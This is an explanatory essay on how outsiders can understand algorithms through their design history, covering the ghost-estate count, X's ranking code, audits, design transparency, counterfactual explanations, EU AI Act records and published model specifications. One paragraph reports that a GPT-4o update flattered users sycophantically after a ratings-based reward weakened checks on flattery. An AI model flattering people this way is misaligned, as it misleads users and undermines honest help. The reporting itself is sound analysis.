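# Understanding algorithms through their design history and through ethnography

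## Why is reading an algorithm not enough to understand it?

An algorithm is a set of defined steps that turns an input into an output. Long division is one example. Computers now run algorithms that rank search results, choose the posts people see on social media and score the risk that a defendant will offend again. Many of the sociologists, lawyers and computer scientists who study these systems complain that the systems are opaque to anyone outside the company or agency that runs them. Some scholars respond by asking why the makers designed a system as they did, and others by doing fieldwork among the people who build and use it.

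Programmers write an algorithm as source code, which is text in a programming language that people can read, such as Java or PHP. Another program usually converts that text into binary instructions for the processor. The geographer Rob Kitchin (2014), in *Thinking critically about and researching algorithms*, describes coding as two translations, in which the programmer first turns a task into a precise set of rules and then turns the rules into code.

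Nobody writes the rules of a trained model one by one. To make a spam filter this way, engineers collect many thousands of messages that people have marked as spam or not spam, and a training program adjusts a large set of numbers until the filter's guesses match the marks. There is still source code for training and running the filter, but the same code could be used for one that catches party invitations, because the difference between the two filters is in the numbers.

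Important algorithms usually run as part of an algorithmic system, which consists of the algorithm and the data, people, organisation and routines that make it work and keep changing it.

### Counting ghost estates

Kitchin's own example of the first translation comes from the Irish property crash, which left housing developments all over the country empty or half built. The press called them ghost estates. In December 2009 he and his colleagues at Maynooth decided to count them, using a commercial database of every property in Ireland. No algorithm for this existed, so they had to settle how many houses make an estate and what share of them must be empty. Kitchin gives the rule as an estate of 10 or more houses where over 50% are vacant or under construction. In code it might look like this:

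```
if houses >= 10 and vacant_or_unfinished / houses > 0.5:
    ghost_estates = ghost_estates + 1
```

An estate of 12 houses fails the rule if 6 are vacant, because the share is exactly 0.5 and the rule requires more than 0.5. If 7 are vacant, the share is about 0.58 and the estate meets the rule. An estate of 9 houses fails even if all of them are empty.

Code is better than prose for showing exactly where a threshold lies. In *Unfolding mapping practices*, Kitchin, Gleeson and Dodge (2012) define a ghost estate as one where "at least a half" of the units are unoccupied or unfinished, but the legend of their map uses "greater than 50%". Maynooth University's *Ghost estates in Ireland* also uses "more than 50 percent". A 12-house estate with 6 vacant houses is a ghost estate under the first wording but not under the others. Anyone with the program could settle the matter by checking whether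 it contains `>` or `>=`.

Reading the program would not explain why the figure is 50%, but the 2012 article does. The team began with 25%, then moved to 30% after looking at the resulting map and discussing it. At that stage they counted only estates that had been under construction for two years or more. They published the map on a blog on 12 January 2010. Kitchin was due to debate the housing minister and a construction industry representative on live television on 25 January. Property interests had already attacked the team's other figures with arguments about parameters, so the team raised the threshold to 50% before the broadcast. They reasoned that nobody could easily deny that a place with half its houses empty was a "ghost estate", and they accepted that the new rule left out many unfinished estates. For example, a long-unfinished development of 12 houses with 4 vacant would have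 qualified at 30% but not at 50%.

The count depended heavily on the choice of rule. The new Maynooth rule produced 621 ghost estates, at a time when the Irish state was preparing to spend an estimated €54 billion on bad property loans. A government survey that May found 2,846 "unfinished estates". Kitchin (2020) explains in *Ghost Estates* that the government counted developments of as few as two homes and required only 10% of units to be vacant in recently completed estates. Of its 2,846 estates, 777 met the Maynooth rule. So most of the gap between the two totals comes from the definition, and the rest, between 621 and 777, must come from the data and the date.

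Programmers sometimes explain their choices in comments, and a conscientious one might have written "raised from 0.3 ahead of the debate" beside the threshold. Such comments are valuable, but they are a record of the design, not part of the algorithm, even though both are in the same file. The computer ignores comments, so the program would count the same estates without them.

### Four sources of opacity

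The ghost estate program is short and the people who wrote it were willing to discuss it, but most systems that worry people are long and have developers who won't discuss them. Researchers often call such a system a black box because outsiders can see only its inputs and outputs. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts have used to score defendants' risk of reoffending, is a standard example. A court can see the answers on the form and the final score, but the calculation that produces the score is proprietary.

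The sociologist Angèle Christin (2020), in *The ethnographer and the algorithm*, lists four reasons why algorithms are opaque, three of them taken from a 2016 analysis by Jenna Burrell. One is secrecy, since companies and public bodies guard their code and data as valuable property. Another is that most people lack the training to read a programming language. The third is that a computer that learns to classify things does so in its own way, "without regard for human comprehension", so even an expert who can read every line may be unable to follow how it reached a decision. Christin adds size as the fourth reason. A 2015 estimate put Google's services at more than 2 billion lines of code, and in a system that large even the programmers often cannot tell which part produced a given result.

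Publishing the code would remove the secrecy only for the files the company chose to publish, and it would leave the other three obstacles in place. Readers without technical training would still depend on those who have it, a trained model would be no easier to follow, and two billion lines of code would take just as long to read. Even the gain over secrecy is uncertain, because outsiders have no simple way to confirm that the company runs the code it published.

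X, the social network that used to be Twitter, offers a test, because it has published much of the code that selects posts for its "For You" feed. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, examined the release of 2025, which runs to roughly 615,000 lines. They began with the feed a user sees and worked backwards, following each decision to the component behind it and checking that the running product really reaches that component. At 13 points the trail left the published code for a model, a service, a list or a setting that X had kept back. Some of these gaps were central. The system predicts how likely a viewer is to like a post, reply to it, repost it and so on, multiplies each probability by a weight, and adds up the results:

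score = (weight for a like × probability of a like) + (weight for a reply × probability of a reply) + …

All 30 such weights in the release were set to 0.0, a placeholder that X replaces when the system runs. A reader could learn that X rewards some kinds of engagement, but not which kinds.

Bekavac and Mayer also found the opposite problem, code that was present but did nothing. The 2023 version boosted authors with a paid blue checkmark, multiplying their scores by 4 for viewers who followed them and by 2 for other viewers. By 2025 those boosts had either been removed or remained only in files that the feed no longer used. The leftover files also referred to 36 settings that the release no longer defined. Bekavac and Mayer say that without their check they would have reported mechanisms that X had already retired.

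In January 2026 X released a new version of its recommender, built around a transformer, the type of trained model that also underlies chatbots. Gregor Wiedemann of the Leibniz Institute for Media Research argued in *Code of X's Algorithm Published* (2026) that the code now revealed less than before, because the system's preferences lay in what the model had learned from users' reactions. In August X added its filters, its model configuration and details of its core ranking, according to a TechCrunch report that Slashdot excerpted as *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. X also published the weights, and *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), a study of the same feed, notes that the weight for a reply had fallen from 13.5 to 5.0. A post with a one-in-ten chance of drawing a reply from a viewer therefore gains 0.5 points from that prediction, down from 1.35.

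That is real progress against secrecy, but it leaves readers of X's code in the same position as readers of the ghost estate program. They can see the exact number, 5.0, but to find out what X was trying to achieve by lowering it, and what else it considered, they would need to learn about the people at the company.

### Other ways of looking

Most researchers who study these systems never see the code. Instead, they run audits, which test a system from its outputs, often by feeding it chosen inputs and comparing the results between groups. The method is older than the internet and is also used to detect discrimination in hiring, where researchers send employers fictitious applications and see who gets a reply. Christin describes how the news organisation ProPublica obtained the files of more than 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, compared them with their COMPAS scores, and concluded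 that the tool discriminated against African Americans. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru built a varied set of face photographs, ran it through three commercial recognition programs, and found that the programs misclassified darker-skinned women far more often than anyone else.

Bekavac and Mayer use "audit" more broadly, to include reading code, but they cite a review of 176 audit studies in which only one had inspected source code directly. They argue for more code reading because testing outputs can show how a system behaves but not why. Reading code can often show why in the mechanical sense, such as which filter removed a post. But "why" can also mean why somebody installed the filter and set it at that strength. The Maynooth team answered that second kind of question about their 50% from memory and notes.

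Kitchin's 2014 paper sets out six ways of researching an algorithm:

1. Read the code, or the plain-language recipe behind it, and trace how it changes from one version to the next.
2. Write an algorithm yourself and keep a critical record of the decisions you make on the way, as one researcher did with a program for sending a walker on a random route through a city.
3. Reverse engineer the system by varying the inputs and comparing the outputs, for instance by typing the same search in two places.
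4. Interview the designers, or carry out an ethnography of the team that writes the code.
5. Study everything that surrounds the algorithm, including the laws, the finance, the procurement documents and the institutions.
6. Watch the algorithm in use, and see how people adapt to it, resist it or turn it to purposes its makers never had in mind.

Ethnography, which comes into the fourth and sixth of these, is research by long observation of people, taking part in their activities and talking with them, in order to learn how they act and what they take for granted. One of Kitchin's examples is a study by Scott Rosenberg, who spent three years with a company that was trying to build a new software product, sitting in on its meetings and reading its chat rooms. (Kitchin's complaint about such studies is that they leave the algorithms themselves unexamined.)

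Kitchin has three objections to reading code as a way to understand an algorithm. First, large programs are often what software engineers call a Big Ball of Mud, a tangle that many people have patched over many years and that even its own programmers struggle to take apart. X's abandoned files are a mild case. Second, the reader has to be a capable programmer and also know the field in which the algorithm operates, such as credit, policing or housing, and few social scientists have both kinds of expertise. Third, reading code cuts the algorithm off from its context. Kitchin borrows a comparison from Stuart Geiger, who studied the software robots that help run Wikipedia, and likens this to studying a law without the debate that led to it, the courts or the police.

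Nick Montfort and nine co-authors were more optimistic in their book about a single line of code, where they insisted that "the working of code is knowable". They argued that every program makes the computer operate in a particular way for some reason, and that a reader can find that reason. They are surely right about a line or a page of code, and Bekavac and Mayer learned a lot from reading 615,000 lines. They found a label for each post's political leaning, which the published code could count but did not use for ranking. The objection about expertise is also weaker than it was in 2014, now that a researcher can ask an AI model to explain an unfamiliar program. The objection about lost context still stands. Even a skilled reader can't learn about the television debate from the number 0.5, because the file contains no record of the debate.

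### Two proposals

One proposal is to explain a system by its design: what its makers built it to do, how they built it, and why they built it that way. The makers would give their reasons and provide records, such as specifications, minutes and earlier versions, so that others could check those reasons.

The other proposal, which the anthropologist Nick Seaver has argued for at length, is to study an algorithmic system the way an ethnographer studies a community. The researcher spends months or years among the people who build, adjust and use the system, and learns about it from what they do.

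For the ghost estates, a good design record would contain the three thresholds, their dates and the reason for the last change. Somebody observing the office that January would also have heard the options that the team dropped without writing them down, and the angry phone calls from people in the property business. But an observer has to be there at the time or find people who were, whereas anyone can read a record ten years later if somebody wrote it honestly and kept it.

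## What can the purpose of a system explain about its decisions?

*The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, by the computer scientist Joshua Kroll (2018), argues that whoever puts a computer system into use has judged it fit for some purpose and must have had reasons for that judgment, such as test results or rising sales. Those reasons exist even if nobody can follow the system's calculations, and the people it affects can demand to hear them. Kroll therefore calls it a category error to describe any system as wholly inscrutable. He argues that critics who do so should examine the people who chose the system, and their power to keep their reasons private, instead of the machinery.

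Online advertising is one of his examples. It is hard to tell why a particular person saw a particular advertisement at a particular time, but the company that runs the system knows why it spends heavily on it, since the system brings in clicks and profit. In aircraft design, a purpose can explain a much smaller detail. If engineers require that the surfaces on the wing always respond when the pilot moves a control, they may fit several motors to each surface so that the others still work if one fails. The requirement explains why the aircraft has more motors than it normally needs.

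Kroll wants outsiders to ask who set a system's requirements and how, which alternatives the makers considered, and why they rejected them. He also wants to know whether a bad outcome would have followed from every alternative or only from the one the makers chose. This matters to anyone the system has harmed, because only in the second case could the makers have avoided the harm by designing it differently.

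Kroll borrows a distinction from logic, where one can define a collection by a rule for membership or by a list of its members. For example, one could define the Maynooth team's ghost estates by the 50% rule or by listing all 621 places. In Kroll's terms, people have an intensional understanding of a system when they know it through its goals and design, and an extensional understanding when they know it through its inputs, outputs and effects. He thinks outsiders need both. He says that information about the design almost always exists, but the people who need it for a review generally can't get it.

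The argument shows that there are reasons to ask for, but they may not explain much. "It raises clicks", for example, is a reason that explains very little about any one advertisement. Kroll also concedes that some organisations apply a learning program to their data without considering what the result should capture. He calls this malpractice, which rightly blames the organisations but gives the people affected no further explanation.

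### Describing a rule and justifying it

*The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) separates two complaints about trained models that people often confuse. A model is inscrutable if its rules are so numerous and entangled that nobody can work through them. It is nonintuitive if people can read a rule but can't see why it should hold. One study found that employees who had installed a web browser that did not come with their computer stayed longer in their jobs. That rule is easy to state and apply, but it is far from obvious that an employer should hire by it.

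People can sometimes recognise a bad rule when they see one, as most who want to open the black box expect. Rich Caruana and his colleagues examined a model that predicted complications from pneumonia and found that it associated asthma with a lower risk of death. The pattern was real, because asthma patients watched their breathing and came to hospital early, where staff treated them quickly as high-risk patients. A doctor can see at once that asthma itself does not protect anybody. Selbst and Barocas then ask what the doctor would have made of a model that used skin cancer instead. The doctor could not tell by common sense whether that link was a fluke of the data or a real discovery.

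Common sense can also mislead. Another well-known model learned to tell wolves from huskies by checking for snow in the background of the photograph. While writing their article, Selbst and Barocas disagreed about which animal had been standing in the snow and had to look it up. They suspect the story would have seemed just as convincing with the animals swapped.

So a description of a rule does not show whether the rule is justified. Selbst and Barocas argue that records of how the developers made it often can. They imagine a lender whose model uses social media data and turns down black applicants more often than white ones. When some of the applicants sue, their lawyer asks the lead engineer what social media has to do with repaying a loan. If she can only answer that "the data says so", a court that insisted on an intuitive link would find against the lender. But the team's records might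 show that it had tested the model with and without the social media data, and that including the data narrowed the racial gap. That would be a good reason to use the data, and nobody could have found it by examining the model.

Selbst and Barocas want such records to cover the values and constraints that shaped the project, how these affected the model, and how people use its output. Sometimes the use alone is enough to judge a system. A lender could use an ordinary prediction of default to find people in poor neighbourhoods who would put up with a high interest rate, and one can condemn that without knowing how the prediction works. They admit that records will not settle everything. If the lender's only defence is that a more sensible model would have cost more, a judge still has to decide how much extra cost would excuse not using it.

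### Four kinds of transparency

Michele Loi, Andrea Ferrario and Eleonora Viganò developed these ideas into a full theory in a 2021 paper, which the philosopher Marianna Ganapini summarises and criticises in *Transparency as design publicity* (2021). They start from how people explain ordinary objects. A chair has legs because its maker wanted it to be stable, and a shaped seat because its maker wanted it to be comfortable. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this reasoning the design stance. Someone who takes the design stance towards an alarm clock expects it to ring at seven because its owner set it to seven, and doesn't need to know whether it has a spring or a chip inside. The reasoning fails if the clock is broken, and it can also fail for algorithms that behave in ways their makers did not intend.

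Loi and his colleagues call an account of this kind, applied to an algorithm, a design explanation. They list what an organisation has to make public for such an explanation to be possible:

- Value transparency means telling people the system's goal, along with any limits such as fairness or privacy, and saying why the goal is worth pursuing and for whom.
- Translation transparency means telling them how the designers turned the goal into something a computer can measure.
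- Performance transparency means telling them how well the system meets the goal, how the designers tested it, and on what data.
- Consistency transparency means proving that the organisation applies the same rule to everyone.

The first three items make up design transparency. The paper treats consistency separately because it depends on how people use the system, but holds that the public needs all four to judge whether a decision is justified. The organisation has to state its choices clearly enough for others to criticise them, but it does not have to persuade its critics.

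Translation is the least familiar item on the list, and they illustrate it with an airline that wants to predict which customers it is losing. The airline could count a customer as lost if she brought in no revenue during the year, or it could also require that she took no flights. A woman who flew twice on free promotional tickets would count as lost only under the first definition. Both definitions serve the same goal, and a model could learn to predict either. A public statement that the airline "identifies customers at risk of leaving" would be true in both cases, and this woman could not learn from it how the airline had classed her.

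### The stadium

Their longer example is a stadium whose owners are considering face recognition at the entrance. The goal is to prevent a terrorist attack, but the system should also be reliable, fair and not too disruptive. The vendor explains that the system compares each visitor's face with a database of terrorists' photographs. When training the system, the vendor treated letting in a terrorist and keeping out an innocent visitor as equally bad, so the aim was to classify as many people correctly as possible. The vendor defined fairness as equal error rates for all legally defined race and gender groups.

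Loi and his colleagues give no figures, so the ones here are invented. Suppose 50,000 people come to a match and 5 of them are on the watch list. The system catches 90% of these, or 4.5 on average, and misses 0.5. It also wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 49,995 visitors, or about 50 people. The alternative is to switch the system off and flag nobody.

| | System on | Flag nobody |
|---|---|---|
| People on the watch list who get in | 0.5 | 5 |
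| Innocent visitors flagged | 50 | 0 |
| Total errors | 50.5 | 5 |
| Visitors classified correctly | 99.90% | 99.99% |

The stadium does better on the vendor's own measure with no system. Having no system even passes the fairness test, because every group then has the same error rates, with no false alarms and every person on the list missed.

To justify running the system, the owners have to say that a missed match is worse than a false alarm. If it is *w* times as bad, the system is worth running when

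0.5*w* + 50 < 5*w*

which means that *w* must be greater than about 11. The same figure comes from comparing the 50 false alarms with the 4.5 people the system catches, since there are about 11 false alarms for each catch.

Nobody could learn this from the stated goal, which hardly anyone would oppose, or from the performance figures. A system that catches 90% of suspects, flags only one innocent person in a thousand and is 99.9% accurate sounds excellent, and a proof of consistency would show only that it treats everyone alike. The problem lies in the translation, where the vendor decided to count a missed suspect and a false alarm equally. Security experts would probably say that a missed terrorist is thousands of times as bad as a false alarm, which would make the system easily worth running. Others might reply that few people on a watch list are planning to attack a football match that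 day, while about 50 innocent people will be stuck at the gate every time. They can have that argument only if the vendor publishes the weights it gave to the two errors.

### What a counterfactual leaves out

Loi and his colleagues want to go beyond the counterfactual explanation, which Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* as a way to explain automated decisions. It tells the person affected the smallest change in the facts that would have produced a different result. Wachter and her colleagues hoped that people could use it to understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time. It is easy to produce, and the company can keep its model secret.

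Take an invented lender that scores applicants like this:

score = income in thousands of euros − 5 × missed payments

The lender gives a loan to anyone who scores at least 30. An applicant who earns €35,000 and has missed two payments scores 25, so the lender turns her down. She would have got the loan if she had earned €5,000 more or missed one payment instead of two.

Both statements are true, and the lender has to choose which to send her, because there is no mathematical way to decide whether €5,000 is a smaller change than one missed payment. Barocas and Selbst, writing with Manish Raghavan in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019), warn that such explanations give decision makers unchecked power. They also point out that the advice is good only if the model stays the same. If the lender raises the threshold to 35 while she is looking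 for a better-paid job, the extra €5,000 will not be enough.

Loi and his colleagues object, more basically, that the applicant learns something about herself but has to take the rule for granted. She isn't told why a missed payment counts as much as €5,000 of income, why the bar is at 30, or why the lender should judge anybody by these facts. She also couldn't discover discrimination from her own case. If a lender uses postcodes and most people in certain postcodes are black, the model can work against black applicants without containing any information about race, so race will never appear in a counterfactual. Conversely, an applicant may learn that she would have got the loan if she had been of another race and conclude that the lender is racist, when in fact the designers included race to equalise the error rates between groups. To tell these cases apart, one has to look at the results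 for many applicants and at what the designers were trying to do.

### Wrong decisions and fair procedure

Even a well-designed system will make mistakes. Banks will refuse loans to people who would have repaid them, and parole boards will deny parole to people who would not have reoffended. It seems odd to explain such a decision by the system's purpose, since the decision defeated that purpose.

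Loi and his colleagues answer with an idea from the political philosopher John Rawls. Rawls held that if a society's institutions are just and officials run them impartially, then each person's share of goods is also just, whatever it is. He judged institutions by their general tendency, not by each result. Similarly, they argue, one should first ask whether an algorithm's goals are worth pursuing, whether the designers translated them reasonably, and whether the system meets them well enough. The information needed to avoid the remaining errors may not exist, may cost too much, or may be something nobody should collect. If the algorithm passes these tests and the organisation applies it consistently, the procedure justifies each decision, including the wrong ones.

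Someone who loses out from a decision may accept all of this and still ask for an exception. For example, a hospital might use software to hold a lottery for a scarce life-saving treatment. An official recognises the head physician's son, skips the lottery and gives him the treatment. That is plainly unfair to the other patients, but if the official did the same for everyone who asked, there would no longer be a lottery.

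People can usually check that a court follows the law, but they can't see how a secret model makes its decisions. Loi and his colleagues rely on work by Kroll and others, who showed that an organisation can use technical means to prove, without revealing its rule, that it applied the same rule to everyone. Retraining is also a problem, because the same person might get a loan in March and not in April. For important decisions, Loi and his colleagues want the organisation to announce each change and justify it by a considerable improvement in performance.

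### Does a good purpose justify a rule nobody can read?

The pneumonia model is a hard case for this theory. Its purpose was good, and its predictions fitted the records, in which patients with asthma did do better. Even if a hospital had applied it with perfect consistency, it would have rated people with asthma as low-risk, and a doctor who trusted it might have sent them home. Caruana's team found the problem by reading the model.

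Loi and his colleagues could reply that the fault lay in the translation. The hospital would want to know which patients needed care, but the records showed how patients fared after receiving it. Someone who examined that step closely could have predicted trouble. I think the reply is correct in principle, though the mismatch is much easier to notice after seeing the strange rule about asthma.

The comparison with Rawls is also imperfect. In his theory, citizens know the rules their institutions follow and can plan their lives around them, but someone who faces an unreadable model knows at best that the same hidden rule applies to everybody else.

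One solution is to use a model that people can read. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, dismiss after-the-fact explanations of black boxes as "fool's gold" and ask policymakers to consider simpler, readable models, while admitting that these are sometimes less accurate. Whether to accept that loss is a design choice, so Kroll's question about alternatives applies to it. A good purpose justifies an unreadable rule much better if the makers tried a readable one and can say how much less accurate it would have been.

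### Contesting a decision

Ganapini likes the theory but would not give up counterfactuals, because they help people check for things that might have gone wrong. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) draw a distinction that helps show why both sides have a point. Justification concerns the use of a model on everybody, recourse means helping a person get a better decision next time, and contestability means giving her enough information to demand that the organisation revoke its decision. Design explanations are mainly about justification, but a person with a grievance usually wants recourse or contestability.

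A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a contract for €10 a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet. Yet the information the company gave her suggested that her credit was very good. Knowing what credit scores are for would not have explained this discrepancy. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company has to describe the procedure it actually applied, so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. Giving her the algorithm is not enough, but it could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

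However, counterfactuals are poorly suited to this. Suppose the lender's record shows two missed payments, but the applicant missed only one. She will spot the error if the lender tells her that one missed payment would have been acceptable, but not if it tells her that she needed another €5,000. With two hundred facts on file, the explanation is unlikely to mention the incorrect one. Huang and Grote propose letting people ask the model a limited number of their own what-if questions. That would help an applicant who already suspects an error, but seeing her file would help her more.

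*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) shows more exactly where the procedural argument holds. A bank might lend only to people whose chance of repaying is above 90%. Anna's data indicate a chance of 85%, so the bank refuses her, although she would have repaid. Ben's data indicate 95%, but the model wrongly estimates 85%, so the bank refuses him as well. Anna is unlucky, and the bank can defend refusing her by pointing to the level of risk it chose. It can't defend refusing Ben that way, because it has broken its own rule.

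Ben would find this hard to prove. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that a counterfactual can at most show that the model makes an error somewhere near his case, which is a weak reason to reverse the decision about him. They say he would have stronger evidence if he could show that the bank holds wrong information about him, that it ignored a fact that would have changed the result, or that other models equally well supported by the data and by theory would have accepted him.

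If two models serve the bank's goal equally well and only one of them accepts Ben, the goal explains why the bank uses a model of this kind but not why it turned him down. Loi and his colleagues would say that the bank should still apply its chosen model consistently, whereas Freiesleben and colleagues think the disagreement makes the refusal indefensible. The bank could satisfy both by having a loan officer review every applicant on whom its good models disagree. Ben would then get a second look under a rule that applies to everyone. Selbst and Barocas describe a credit union with a similar policy, where staff review every applicant whose predicted risk of default is between 40% and 60%.

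## How can an outsider find out why a system was designed as it was?

Most of the records that Kroll, Selbst and Barocas want to see are inside the organisations that build the systems. Sometimes an organisation discloses its reasons for a design because a law requires it to or because it wants people's trust. If it doesn't, a researcher has to reconstruct those reasons from whatever the makers left behind.

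### The file that European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that develop high-risk AI systems to record the reasons for their design choices. High-risk systems include many of those that sort job applicants, assess borrowers or assist the police. The company has to keep a technical file on each system, and the European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists what the file must contain. The company has to state the system's intended purpose, what it is "designed to optimise for", and "the key design choices including the rationale and assumptions made". It also has to explain why its performance measures are appropriate, describe later changes to the system, and include test reports dated and signed by the people responsible.

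Such a file would probably have exposed the mistake in the stadium example, because the vendor would have had to write down how it weighed the two kinds of error and why.

The list is weaker on the alternatives that Kroll asks about. Companies have to describe only the trade-offs they made in meeting the Act's requirements. A lender could give sound reasons for choosing a complicated model without mentioning that it had tried a readable one that did nearly as well.

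*Annex XI* uses almost the same wording for general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Their makers must record the key design choices, the reasons and assumptions behind them, and what the model is designed to optimise for, along with details of the training data and computing power. If a model is capable enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, the maker must also describe how it evaluated the model and, where applicable, how testers attacked it and how the company adjusted its behaviour. These requirements are flexible, because the contents need only be "appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model".

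Few people can read any of it. The European Commission's *Article 53* page sets out who gets what in the case of a general-purpose model:

| Reader | What the maker has to provide |
|---|---|
| The EU's AI Office and national authorities | The Annex XI file, if they request it |
| Companies that build the model into their own products | Information about its capabilities and limitations |
| The public | A summary of the content used for training |

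Officials have to keep what they receive confidential. The law firm Hogan Lovells describes the file on a high-risk system as information for national authorities and for deployers, the organisations that use the system. A job applicant whom the system rejects is therefore not one of the file's intended readers.

Oddly, Article 53 also exempts a company from writing the file if it releases a model under an open licence and publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, unless the model poses systemic risk. Lawmakers may have made this exemption because they thought anyone could examine such a model. But weights are the numbers that training produced, and they don't explain why the developers chose that training data or that goal. Similarly, the Maynooth team's 0.5 was public, but the number itself didn't explain why the team chose it.

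The duties linked to the two annexes apply from different dates. Makers of general-purpose models have had to comply since 2 August 2025, but have until 2 August 2027 for models already on the market by then, according to the European Commission. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*). The duties for high-risk systems were due to begin on the same day for standalone systems in sensitive areas, and a year later for systems that are part of regulated products such as medical devices, but an amending regulation postponed both dates. The new dates are 2 December 2027 and August 2028 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*).

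So in December 2026 the developer of a new chatbot model already has to record the reasons for its design choices, while the developer of a hiring system has another year before it must do so. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the amendments only gave Brussels more time. People who want the design files also object to the delay, but for the opposite reason.

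### What AI companies publish about their intentions

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a long statement of how their models should behave. The companies use these statements to guide training, but they can't program a trained model to obey them, so the statements differ from ordinary engineering specifications. Outsiders can use them to judge whether a strange answer is a fault or a design choice.

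OpenAI released its Model Spec in May 2024 and has revised it repeatedly. Much of it concerns conflicting instructions. OpenAI's rules come first, then those of the company that has built a product on the model, then those of the person using it. Many rules come with a sample request, a good answer and a bad one. In the 2025 editions, OpenAI gives three aims: to be useful to developers and users, to prevent serious harm, and to protect its licence to operate from legal and reputational damage. OpenAI's frankness about the third aim helps a reader guess why some rules exist. If a model won't print the full lyrics of a song, for example, a reader can suspect that the risk of lawsuits was part of the reason.

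Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude is more than 20,000 words long and gives reasons for most of its requests. The company's first constitution, from 2023, was a list of short principles, some of them adapted from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. In the later version, Anthropic asks Claude to put safety, by which it chiefly means not undermining human oversight, ahead even of its other ethical values. It does so because training is unreliable and could give a model bad values that it doesn't recognise, which people would then need to be able to correct. This is a proper design explanation because it identifies both the choice and the failure that the choice guards against. Anthropic also writes that Claude's commercial success is central to its mission, and concedes that a wiser civilisation would develop AI with more caution and less commercial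 pressure.

The main gap in both documents is between the aim and the finished model. A reader doesn't learn how either company turned "be honest" into something that training could reward, or what happened when honesty conflicted with pleasing the user. Loi and his colleagues call this step translation. Both documents also contain little about rejected alternatives or who inside each company disagreed. OpenAI acknowledges that the public Spec may not include every detail and that its models don't yet fully follow it. Anthropic's constitution does not cover some of the company's specialised models.

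To find out why a system behaves as it does, an outsider may need an account of how it was developed as well as a statement of what its designers intended. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its model GPT-4o, and users soon complained that it flattered them excessively. The Model Spec, which sets out how OpenAI intends its models to behave, already told them not to be sycophantic, so nobody could have explained the flattery from the Spec. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and then published an account of what had gone wrong. It had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the rewards that kept flattery in check. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but the company released it because the measured results and the trials with users looked good.

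The two kinds of disclosure would be more useful together. An official with a model's Annex XI file could compare what the company told the authorities about its optimisation goals with what it told the public, but outsiders cannot.

### Working backwards

Researchers who have no such file can start with version histories. Programmers normally keep their code in a system that stores every change with its date and author, and often a short note on the reason. If the makers publish only occasional snapshots, the history is much less detailed. Researchers can work out from X's releases that the boost for paying authors ended between 2023 and 2025, but not who ended it or why. Old editions of OpenAI's Model Spec are also available. In 2024 one of its headings was "Don't try to change anyone's mind". In February 2025 OpenAI replaced it with a section on seeking the truth together with the user.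 A reader can date this change to within nine months but can only guess at the arguments behind it.

Memos reveal motives better, because people write them to persuade colleagues. *Five Points for Anger, One for a "Like"* (2021), by Jeremy Merrill and Will Oremus of the *Washington Post*, uses leaked Facebook documents to trace how the company weighted emoji reactions when it ranked posts. In 2017 Facebook began to count each reaction, including the angry face, as worth five likes, because it thought that posts which drew many reactions kept people engaged. Staff soon warned that this could favour provocative posts, and data scientists at the company later confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. Facebook cut the angry face's weight to zero in September 2020. X's published weights lack this kind of history. But leaked memos are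 only a selection, and the person who leaks them usually wants to make a case.

Patents are public and dated. Larry Page's patent on PageRank, which he filed in January 1998, explains how to score a web page by the links that point to it. It was written to secure a legal claim, so it describes the mechanism well but is a poor guide to what else Page had in mind. His other concerns appear in the research paper he and Sergey Brin published the same year, in which they warned that search engines funded by advertising would be biased towards advertisers. Owners also don't have to use what they patent, so a patent alone doesn't prove that a product works as described.

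Interviews can fill some of the gaps, and they are also a large part of fieldwork. But people misremember, as the cryptography case below shows.

Vern Glaser, Neil Pollock and Luciana D'Adderio propose a way to put such material together in *The Biography of an Algorithm* (2021). They argue that an algorithm changes over time and as it moves between settings, so a researcher should follow it through the important moments in its history rather than treat it as a finished tool that an organisation picks up and uses. Pollock and Robin Williams had already taken this approach to the large software packages that firms use for accounts and personnel. A researcher who watches one office install such a package may take an awkward feature for a local mistake, when the supplier had built it years earlier for a different customer.

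A biography of COMPAS, the tool that scores defendants, can show how its purpose changed after it was built. In 2013 a Wisconsin man appealed against a sentence that a judge had based partly on his score, and the tool's co-creator, Tim Brennan, testified that he had not designed it for sentencing. *Machine Bias* (ProPublica, 2016) reports that Brennan told the court he had originally wanted to stay away from the courts because he was interested in reducing crime, not in punishment, but had softened as he realised how many decisions the courts make. Someone who asked only what COMPAS was built to do would miss this change.

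The drawback of the method is that it has no natural end. Every algorithm has predecessors, suppliers and customers, and the researcher has to decide which of them to include in its biography. Two researchers could choose different moments and write different but equally accurate biographies.

### A history of ImageNet

Data sets have histories too. ImageNet is a collection of about 14 million photographs that Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues began publishing in 2009. In 2012, a neural network won ImageNet's annual competition by a wide margin, which helped start the current era of AI. Li's team took the categories from WordNet, a dictionary-like English database from the 1980s, collected candidate pictures from search engines, and paid tens of thousands of people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk website to confirm what each picture showed.

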